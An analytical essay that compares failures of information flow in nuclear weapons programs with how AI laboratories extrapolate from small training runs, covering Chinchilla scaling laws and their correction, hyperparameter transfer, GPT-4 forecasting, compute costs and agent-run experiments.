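The reviewers agree that bad management was one cause of the slowdown, but they raise several serious objections. Matthew Fuhrmann questions how Hymans classifies states. The Soviet Union, which Fuhrmann regards as neopatrimonial, built its bomb faster than any country except the United States. The United States scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses as a rough measure of institutions.

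Hymans replied that states lie on a spectrum and can move along it. In China, Mao's faction competed with one that favored rules and administration, and the nuclear program did well when Mao's opponents had the upper hand. This is a fair description of China, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a scholar who already knows how a project ended chooses which faction or trend to emphasize. Hymans calls the index very crude and relies on case studies instead. India and Yugoslavia have roughly the same score, but he counts India, which succeeded, as a strongly legal-rational state because of the civil service it inherited from British rule.

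The index alone gives the theory only modest support. Fuhrmann, in McAllister and colleagues, lists ten low-scoring states that pursued the bomb. Four succeeded, five failed, and Iran's outcome was undecided. Six of the seven other states that pursued it succeeded. If scores were unrelated to success, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about one time in eight.

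Export controls are another possible explanation for the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, came into force in 1970, just when projects began to fail. Hymans answers that the controls and inspections were weak until the 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began. Iraq's purchases of equipment in Germany and elsewhere in the late 1980s support this. But the treaty may have harmed these programs indirectly. Governments that had signed it had to work in secret, and Kampani argues that secrecy prevents the institutions that would normally check a program's claims from doing so.

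War and sabotage also ended or delayed some projects. In 2007 an Israeli air raid destroyed a reactor under construction in Syria, which Hymans concedes was apparently a major setback. He thinks the 1981 raid on Iraq had the opposite effect and turned Saddam's vague interest into a firm commitment. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that the 1981 raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced that program onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The 1991 war then stopped the program altogether. Hymans replies that American bombs mostly missed the nuclear sites and that the project had already crumbled from within. His argument depends on his disputed judgment of how far Iraq still had to go.

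Some of the six failures may also have been political choices. South Korea stopped under American pressure, and Fuhrmann suggests that Brazil had less need for a bomb as its security improved. Hymans tried to allow for differences in commitment by counting only projects with firm backing from top leaders, although he admits that commitment varied even among those.

Kampani's criticism of the Iraqi case most directly concerns management. He says Saddam left the scientists largely alone between 1981 and 1987, and they still achieved little. Kampani blames Jafar, who insisted on an unproven variant of a known method and kept staff from sharing information, and adds that Iraq lacked skilled people and industry. Hymans answers that Saddam "always had his fingers around his nuclear scientists' necks", and that Kamel made the pressure unbearable. The April 1987 meeting fits this reply, since those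 present feared Saddam even though he wasn't giving them daily orders. But the meeting doesn't show that fear had caused the technical problems they were hiding.

### Richter's fusion claim

Argentina's best-known nuclear failure involved an outright false claim. After the Second World War, its government recruited at least 184 scientists and engineers from Germany. One was Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications. In 1948 President Juan Perón put Richter in charge of a secret program, and Richter built a large laboratory on an island in the Andes.

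Richter was trying to achieve controlled fusion, a steady release of energy that could in principle run a power station. He was not trying to build a bomb, and Argentina is not among Hymans's seventeen weapons projects. In March 1951 Perón announced that Richter had succeeded. Hymans says Richter had badly misread the results of his experiment.

Physicists abroad immediately ridiculed the announcement, and Hymans writes that Perón realized the mistake only after they did. Argentina's physicists had little influence by then, because Perón's support for Richter had alienated them. Enrique Gaviola, the head of their association, offered to serve the president only as a member of Richter's firing squad. In September 1952 a commission that included the physicist José Balseiro inspected the laboratory and found no evidence of fusion, and the government then closed the project.

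Richter worked out of public view for less than three years, and his claim survived for eighteen months after Perón announced it. Publicity brought in critics whom the president could not dismiss, and the inspection convinced the government that the claim was false. The experiment had always been easy to examine, but before the inspection no competent person independent of Richter had been allowed to do so.

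### Tests that left the question open

Even the result of an explosive test can remain in dispute for years. On 11 May 1998 India exploded several devices and announced that one of them, a thermonuclear device (hydrogen bomb), had yielded about 45 kilotons. Many foreign seismologists estimated that all of that day's explosions together yielded much less. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated preparations at the test site for India's defense research organization, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its intended yield.

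The scientists who had led the atomic energy program rejected this and pointed to chemical analysis of samples from the site. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the disagreement because the strength of a seismic signal depends on the local rock as well as the yield, several devices exploded at almost the same moment, and the government has not released all its data. Eleven years after the explosion, senior insiders still disagreed about whether it had worked.

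North Korea's first test was more informative. American intelligence agencies had concluded from estimates of the country's plutonium that it possessed one or two nuclear weapons by the 1990s. When North Korea tested a device in October 2006, the yield was below one kiloton, though it had reportedly told China to expect about four. Hymans says the test "essentially fizzled" and made clear that North Korea had no working weapons. That goes somewhat too far, since one poor result cannot show whether every other device would work. But foreign governments had no comparable evidence before the test, and it corrected an estimate that had stood for about a decade.

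### The missing intermediate steps

North Korea is the best example of scarce tests letting failure go unnoticed. Most failed programs don't fit this pattern, because none of the six on Hymans's list ever exploded a device. Libya never came close to having one. Iraq had made no highly enriched uranium of its own, and its 1990 attempt to build a single bomb from reactor fuel supplied by France and Russia made almost no progress. Even if Libya and Iraq had been allowed twenty explosive tests a year, observers would have learned nothing about either program, because neither country had a device to test.

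They did have smaller trials, and these worked as trials should. Iraq's pilot runs gave unreliable results, its rotor cracked, and its staff could weigh the uranium they had made. The information failed to travel upward. The formula for how long a fault stays hidden therefore needs another term:

expected delay = interval between trials ÷ (chance that a trial reveals the fault × chance that the bad result reaches the ruler)

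Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program runs a pilot trial every month, each trial has an even chance of revealing a fault, and one bad result in twenty reaches the ruler. The ruler would then wait an average of 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05), or 40, months to learn of a fault. Doubling the number of trials would cut the wait to 20 months, while keeping monthly trials but reporting every bad result would cut it to two. If the same frightened officials screen every report, the chance of a bad result getting through may be close to zero, and extra trials would hardly help.

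Kampani, in McAllister and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Rulers are generalists who cannot judge their experts, so they depend on institutions that examine technical claims independently. Hymans recommends a different remedy, autonomy for scientists, but a scientist with full control over the work and nobody to check it could turn out to be either Nie Rongzhen's ideal employee or another Ronald Richter.

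Explosive tests could still matter indirectly, because a ruler who expects a test by a fixed date has at least one milestone that is hard to fake. Saddam had instead accepted a promise of an unspecified breakthrough. Kampani also asks why the same regime succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons but failed to build a nuclear bomb. One possible reason is that even a ruler with no training can see whether a missile flies. But missiles were also easier to buy abroad and needed no enriched uranium, so the comparison doesn't show whether better feedback or an easier task explains the success.

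## How do AI laboratories use small training runs to plan large ones?

Nuclear programs had to test a weapon's parts separately, but an AI laboratory can train a small version of its whole product. A small language model predicts text and learns in the same way as a large one, so its loss reflects the whole training process at a smaller scale. Laboratories train a series of these models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to predict the loss of the largest model they can afford.

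Laboratories rely on small runs because they can't adjust a full-scale run by trial and error. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) says that developers can typically train their largest models only once, so they have to choose good settings beforehand.

### A ladder of small models

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. When compute is fixed, doubling the model's size means halving the text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text.

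The team used three methods. In the first, it trained each size of model for several lengths of time and found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, it fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each. Within each budget, an intermediate size had the lowest loss, because the smallest models could not learn enough from the text and the largest were trained on too little of it. A line through the nine best sizes predicted the best size for bigger budgets. In the third, the team fitted a formula to all the final losses.

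Every model on the ladder needs good hyperparameters, or developers will mistake the effects of poor tuning for the effects of size. A scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 was inaccurate partly for this reason. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run. The 2020 study used the same learning-rate schedule for every model and estimated the results of shorter runs from losses partway through longer ones, before the learning rate had come down. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made short runs look worse than they were.

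The two laws differ greatly on how to use additional compute. With ten times the compute, the 2020 law calls for a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, to roughly 3.2 times their original size. They tested this by training two models with the same compute, one of 4.7 billion parameters based on the 2020 law and one of 2.8 billion based on their own. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

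Laboratories had already built full-scale models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's Gopher on about one. A mistaken conclusion from small experiments therefore influenced some of the most expensive training runs of the time, and other small experiments corrected it only about two years later.

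The smallest models are the hardest to tune. Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen settings and counted how many came close to the best loss for their size. At 4 million parameters 7.9 percent did, and at 134 million 28.1 percent did, so finding a good setting at random would take about 13 tries on average for the smaller model and about four for the larger. When the team tried only 4 or 16 settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They fitted the law to models of up to 34 million parameters and checked it on models of 67 million to 268 million.

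### The formula and the best model size

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. A computer program searches for the values of the five constants that make the formula best match the losses of the small models.

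The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, doubling the parameters reduces the second term by about 21 percent, and doubling the text reduces the third by about 18 percent.

The best size for a given amount of compute, C, follows from the formula. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

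A larger N makes the second term smaller and the third term larger. The loss is lowest where these effects cancel, which is where the derivative of L with respect to N is zero. Taking the derivative and multiplying by N gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting C/(6N) for D again and collecting the powers of N gives:

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. With the published values, N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55.

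The loss falls slowly as compute grows. When a laboratory always uses the best N and D for its compute C, the part of the loss above E shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts αβ/(α+β) at about 0.154. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above E, and halving that part of the loss takes about 90 times the compute.

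### Testing the prediction with Chinchilla

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The three methods indicated that the best model for the same compute would have only 40 to 70 billion parameters. This was a long extrapolation, since Gopher's compute was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. The team chose 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens and called the model Chinchilla. For that model the published formula gives:

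L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives a probability of about 14.4 percent (e^−1.94) to the token that comes next. For Gopher, the formula gives a loss of 1.99, which corresponds to a probability of about 13.6 percent.

This small difference in loss corresponded to a large difference in ability. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It was also cheaper to use because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

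The result supports the advice to train smaller models on more text. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because the team had only two large runs to compare and none at intermediate sizes. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters), which improves results by itself.

A developer with many users may also choose a smaller model than the one that would reach the lowest loss for the same training compute, because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. By the usual formula, training it took more compute than training Chinchilla, although the model was about a ninth of the size.

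### The error in the published fit

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published formula did not fit the data it was fitted to. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from the positions and colors of dots in a published graph, then repeated the fit to get new constants. The last two rows below give the losses predicted using each set of constants.

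| | Published fit, 2022 | Corrected fit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |

Hoffmann and colleagues made two mistakes. They rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13 percent for a typical training text of 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program also averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this.

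The early stop also made the results look much too certain. The original paper put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the original paper probably used fewer than 500.

The problem also appears in the condition for the best size, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, the published constants make the left side 0.028 and the right side 0.046, so according to the formula the team should have trained a smaller model on more text. With the corrected constants, both sides are about 0.028.

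DeepMind avoided the consequences because it had not relied on the formula alone. The other two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, and the team used that ratio for Chinchilla. The third method alone would have led to a model of about 40 billion parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the results under various alterations and confirmed the original advice. The correction roughly halves the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher but leaves Chinchilla ahead, so the original curve was good enough to choose between the two plans even though its exact forecasts were wrong.

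### Carrying hyperparameters to the large model

Once a laboratory has chosen N and D, it still needs a learning rate and other settings for the large run, and it can't safely copy them from a small model. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) trained image classifiers with layers from 256 to 8,192 units wide. The best learning rate changed about tenfold over that range, and the best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly in the widest one.

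This happens because each unit in a layer adds up signals from every unit in the previous layer. At the start of training, the parameters are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. A training step then changes many parameters in a coordinated way, and the effects of those changes add up instead of canceling. In a simple two-layer network, their combined effect on the output grows in proportion to the width. If the network is 32 times as wide, the same learning rate can change its output about 32 times as much.

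Maximal update parametrization corrects for this by adjusting the settings to the model's width. It starts the output layer with smaller parameters and gives each kind of layer its own learning rate, so one training step has about the same effect at any width. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, the learning rate for the inner layers is inversely proportional to width, so a model eight times as wide uses an eighth of the rate. With these adjustments, the base learning rate that was best for image classifiers 128 units wide was also best for those 8,192 units wide.

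A laboratory can then set up the large model in this way, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings to the large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used its settings for one of 6.7 billion, more than 160 times as large. The large model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took 7 percent as much computation as pretraining the large model once.

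The method fails for settings that stop a model from memorizing its training data, and the best settings may change with different data or a different task. The theory applies to width. Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that settings also carry over when the number of layers or the length of training changes, but there is no theoretical guarantee that they will.

Some laboratories fit scaling laws to the best settings as well as to the loss, so that they can extrapolate the learning rate for a large run. Lourie and colleagues think many such methods work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their settings. If so, a slightly wrong learning rate would do little harm in a large run but could distort the scaling curve if used in a small one.

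### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI used a similar procedure for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that extensive tuning of such a large model was not feasible, so the company built training methods that behave predictably at different sizes. It then forecast the model's final loss with a simpler formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative, so the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the formula to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the full-scale run began, without using any of that run's results. The forecast closely matched the final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training text.

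A forecast like this also helps staff find faults. If a run's final loss is far above the curve, they have reason to look for an error in the code, the data or the settings. Without the curve, they would have little idea what loss to expect from a model larger than any they had trained before.

OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write short programs, as measured by the HumanEval benchmark. It extrapolated from models trained with at most one-thousandth of the compute and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It divided the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the predictions were accurate for most groups. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

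The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. Researchers can estimate how often a small model solves a problem only if the model occasionally succeeds, and small models almost never solve the hardest problems. This limits the method where a forecast would be most useful, because laboratories build larger models partly to do things that their small models can't.

For some tasks, the trend among small models was even misleading. One was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, so extrapolating from them would have predicted another decline, but GPT-4 did much better.

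The report is useful evidence that a laboratory can forecast loss across a very large gap in compute. But OpenAI published the forecasts only after it knew the results, and it chose which ones to publish. It also kept the model's size, compute and training data secret, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise.

### What the experiments cost

Lourie and colleagues calculate that one training run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million, 1,024 at 34 million, or 64 at 134 million.

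The upper part of a ladder therefore takes a lot of compute. In their comparison of two model designs, 256 of the 1,535 runs were at 134 million parameters, and by the same arithmetic those runs took about 86 percent of the compute. The hundreds of runs at 4 million parameters together took less than 1 percent. A laboratory can repeat its smallest experiments almost freely, but it has to limit how often it runs the ones that most resemble the final product.

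In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what share of spending on research and development (R&D) compute went to final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI's total spending on this compute is also an estimate, but MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, disclosed theirs when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
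|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the compute each released model needed, the chips' speed and hourly price, and how efficiently the companies used them. These estimates are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model's family, the share would be about 12 percent.

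The remaining money paid for experiments, but also for generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments probably still cost more than the final runs. At OpenAI, this would be true if experiments made up a little over a tenth of the remaining spending, and at MiniMax if they made up about three-tenths. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

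These companies also spend more on compute than on researchers. According to Epoch AI, the research organization that published Denain and Wu's analysis, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025. MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff in the first nine months of that year. A company that chooses its experiments badly therefore wastes money on its largest development expense, even though each small run costs little.

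### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents such as Karpathy's can run small experiments quickly, but it is less clear whether this has sped up AI progress as a whole. Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Agents were automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. The following month, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

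The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from a months-long investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had unusually deep access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

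Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The company told investors that it might reach it soon. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

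Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, according to Anthropic, it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's, because the two companies may use agents differently and their assessments relied on different evidence.

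The kind of work agents do well may explain part of the disagreement. METR published new test results later in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check but were weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

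Agents are well suited to lowering the loss of a small model because a computer can check the result within minutes. Choosing a research direction or deciding which small-scale improvements to include in a full-scale run is harder to score, and it can take much longer to learn whether the choice was right.

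## How often do small-scale results hold at large scale?

Laboratories use small training runs to predict a large model's loss, to choose between methods or training data, and to predict how well the large model will perform on particular tasks. Researchers have tested all three uses by training models of several sizes and comparing predictions with results. Small runs predict loss best and scores on individual tasks worst.

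### Why the 2020 scaling law gave the wrong advice

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell smoothly as model size, training text and compute grew, and later studies found the same pattern. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to use additional compute did not hold up. They estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated about C^0.5.

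Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning-rate schedule. Two years later, *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found that this explanation was mostly wrong. Porian's team started from a close copy of the 2020 setup, corrected one feature at a time, and remeasured the exponent after each correction. This took more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters.

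| Setup, with each correction added to the last | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Count the calculations in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

The copy gives a higher exponent because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 and then lowered it to 0.73 to correct for batch size. The experiment in the last row kept the learning rate constant, so the newer law does not depend on lowering the rate during training.

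The last layer of a language model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates a small model's compute by as much as 90 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the larger models. The 2020 study also gave every model the same warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for the small models was longer than the best length for the whole training run. The study also fixed the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments, at about half a million tokens, so small models received only a few hundred adjustments.

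All these choices distorted the results of the smallest models most. Because the errors shrank as the models grew, they changed the slope of the line, which researchers use to extrapolate. An error of the same proportion at every size would have shifted the line without changing its slope.

Even perfect measurements could have led to the same mistake. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) assumes the 2022 law is true and uses it to simulate losses for 20 models in the 2020 size range. The analysis then leaves out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, as Kaplan and colleagues did. The resulting exponent is close to theirs, even though the simulated models have no tuning problems.

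The bad advice was also nearly harmless at the scale where OpenAI's researchers had tested it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the two laws lead to similarly efficient training within the 2020 study's range, but that the gap grows beyond it. At the amount of compute typically used for a notable model in 2023, following the newer law cuts the compute needed for the same loss by a factor of 3.7. Xenon caused a similar problem at Hanford, because its effect was too weak to notice in low-power reactors.

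### Scaling laws from very small models

After this episode, many researchers distrusted small models, but Lourie and colleagues got an accurate scaling law from them by trying 256 settings at each size. They fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked it on models with up to 268 million. Training a model of that size takes about 64 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

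Other refinements made the law more precise. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and text halved the law's squared error at 268 million parameters, and lowering the learning rate during training cut it by 98 percent. Porian and colleagues had found that lowering the learning rate hardly affected the best division of compute between model and text, so a detail that matters a great deal for one forecast can have little effect on another.

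Lourie and colleagues also found that six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable scaling law, although the choice of count had caused much of the 2020 error. The two findings may be compatible, because a different count can change the recommended model size while still predicting loss well.

Errors grew as predictions moved further from the data. The team fitted several laws to separate samples, each with 128 runs at every size from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed closely near those sizes but spread apart at larger ones, because their estimates of E, the loss in the Chinchilla formula that no amount of scale removes, varied widely. Small models give little information about E, which makes up more of the loss as models grow. With the corrected constants, it accounts for about 45 percent of the predicted loss of a 34-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens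 per parameter, and 92 percent of Chinchilla's.

Two other studies from 2026 also describe limits on extrapolation. *Skaling* reports that the Chinchilla formula's error on runs far outside the fitted range is about three times its error on runs inside it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* shows that if every small model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter, model size and the amount of training text always grow together, so the fit cannot separate their effects. The problem is worse when the model sizes are close together.

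Lourie and colleagues then used small models to settle a design question whose answer they already knew. A transformer, the type of network behind almost all large language models, contains normalization layers, which keep its signals within a steady range. The original 2017 design put these layers after each main processing step (post-norm). In 2018 other researchers moved them before each step (pre-norm), which made training more stable. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of training text. The field settled on pre-norm only in 2020, after a theoretical analysis.

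The team tried 511 settings for post-norm at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million, and 128 settings for pre-norm at each size. It fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. Pre-norm was easier to tune and did better across the sizes tested. Whether it would stay ahead at larger sizes is less clear, because the prediction depends on E. If each design has its own value of E, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually wins at some untested size, but pre-norm stays ahead if both have the same value.

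The researchers chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and because they trusted the curves most in the range close to the data. Those are good reasons, but they involve judgment, which is easier when the accepted answer is known. A laboratory comparing two new designs would have had the same ambiguous curves but no accepted answer to check them against.

### New methods that lose their advantage

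Developers more often want to know whether a new method beats the current one, and by how much. Optimizers are a good test because researchers have proposed many of them and often report that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured speed-up as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer used.

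When every optimizer was carefully tuned, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Many earlier claims of faster training relied on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

The remaining advantage shrank as models grew. The best optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times as fast at 300 million to 520 million, and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size they no longer improved benchmark scores. The average over ten benchmarks was 67.15 percent with AdamW and 66.98 percent with Muon, one of the strongest alternatives. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but the team did not train a model that large.

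The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training text. Muon did best at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times the ratio. Rankings could also change during training, because loss falls quickly when the learning rate is lowered near the end. A researcher who stops runs early to save compute may choose the wrong optimizer.

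A study by Semenov and colleagues at about the same time ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to their own use of batches several times larger. Both teams experimented extensively on small models and still disagreed about the order, so laboratories have to match the full-scale run in other conditions, such as batch size, as well as in model size.

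Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, was trained with a variant of Muon anyway. Its success shows that Muon can work at full scale, but one large run cannot show whether AdamW would have done as well or better.

### Methods that gain from scale

Other methods become more valuable as compute grows, so small experiments understate their value. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of those gains by removing individual innovations from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

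The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted total of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, but the actual total was 7.9 times. A laboratory that tests improvements one at a time and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate the combined gain.

The team then trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million to see how the gains changed with scale. A modern transformer and one without most of the improvements made since 2017 had almost the same scaling exponent, so the improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one.

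This follows from the different exponents. Suppose the reducible part of the loss (the part above E) falls as C^−p with the old method and as C^−q with the new one, where q is larger. To match the old method at compute C, the new method needs compute proportional to C^(p/q). The saving is therefore:

saving ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If p is 80 percent of q, the saving grows as C^0.2, so 100,000 times the compute makes it ten times as large.

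Extrapolating to 2023 compute, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from moving from LSTMs to early transformers at 352 times. The Chinchilla correction and the smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360 times. The extrapolation reaches over 100,000 times the compute needed to train a 29-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, and nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale to check it. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow their gap with transformers. The 2024 estimate had treated the effect of changes in scaling exponents as negligible, based on tests of historical data.

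*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favored large scale but offers another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because compute was growing, and they might have found others if it had not been. An extreme version of the dependence on scale is:

capability = compute × (the smaller of algorithm quality and compute)

In this model, better algorithms are useless to a laboratory without the compute to exploit them, and small experiments would not reveal their value.

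Researchers testing only small models would still have found that the transformer beats the LSTM, since an advantage of 7.9 times is large enough to detect, but they would have underestimated the advantage. A method that does worse at small scale and better at large scale is a more serious problem, because a laboratory is likely to drop it after the first trials. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but do not report an example.

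### Choosing training data

Training data may matter more than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better models.

Researchers cannot settle such comparisons by looking at loss. When two models learn from the same corpus (body of text), the one with the lower loss has learned more of it. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that these models have similar abilities at equal loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. But models trained on different corpora learn different material. A model trained on computer code may have a low loss because code is easy to predict, without being better at answering questions.

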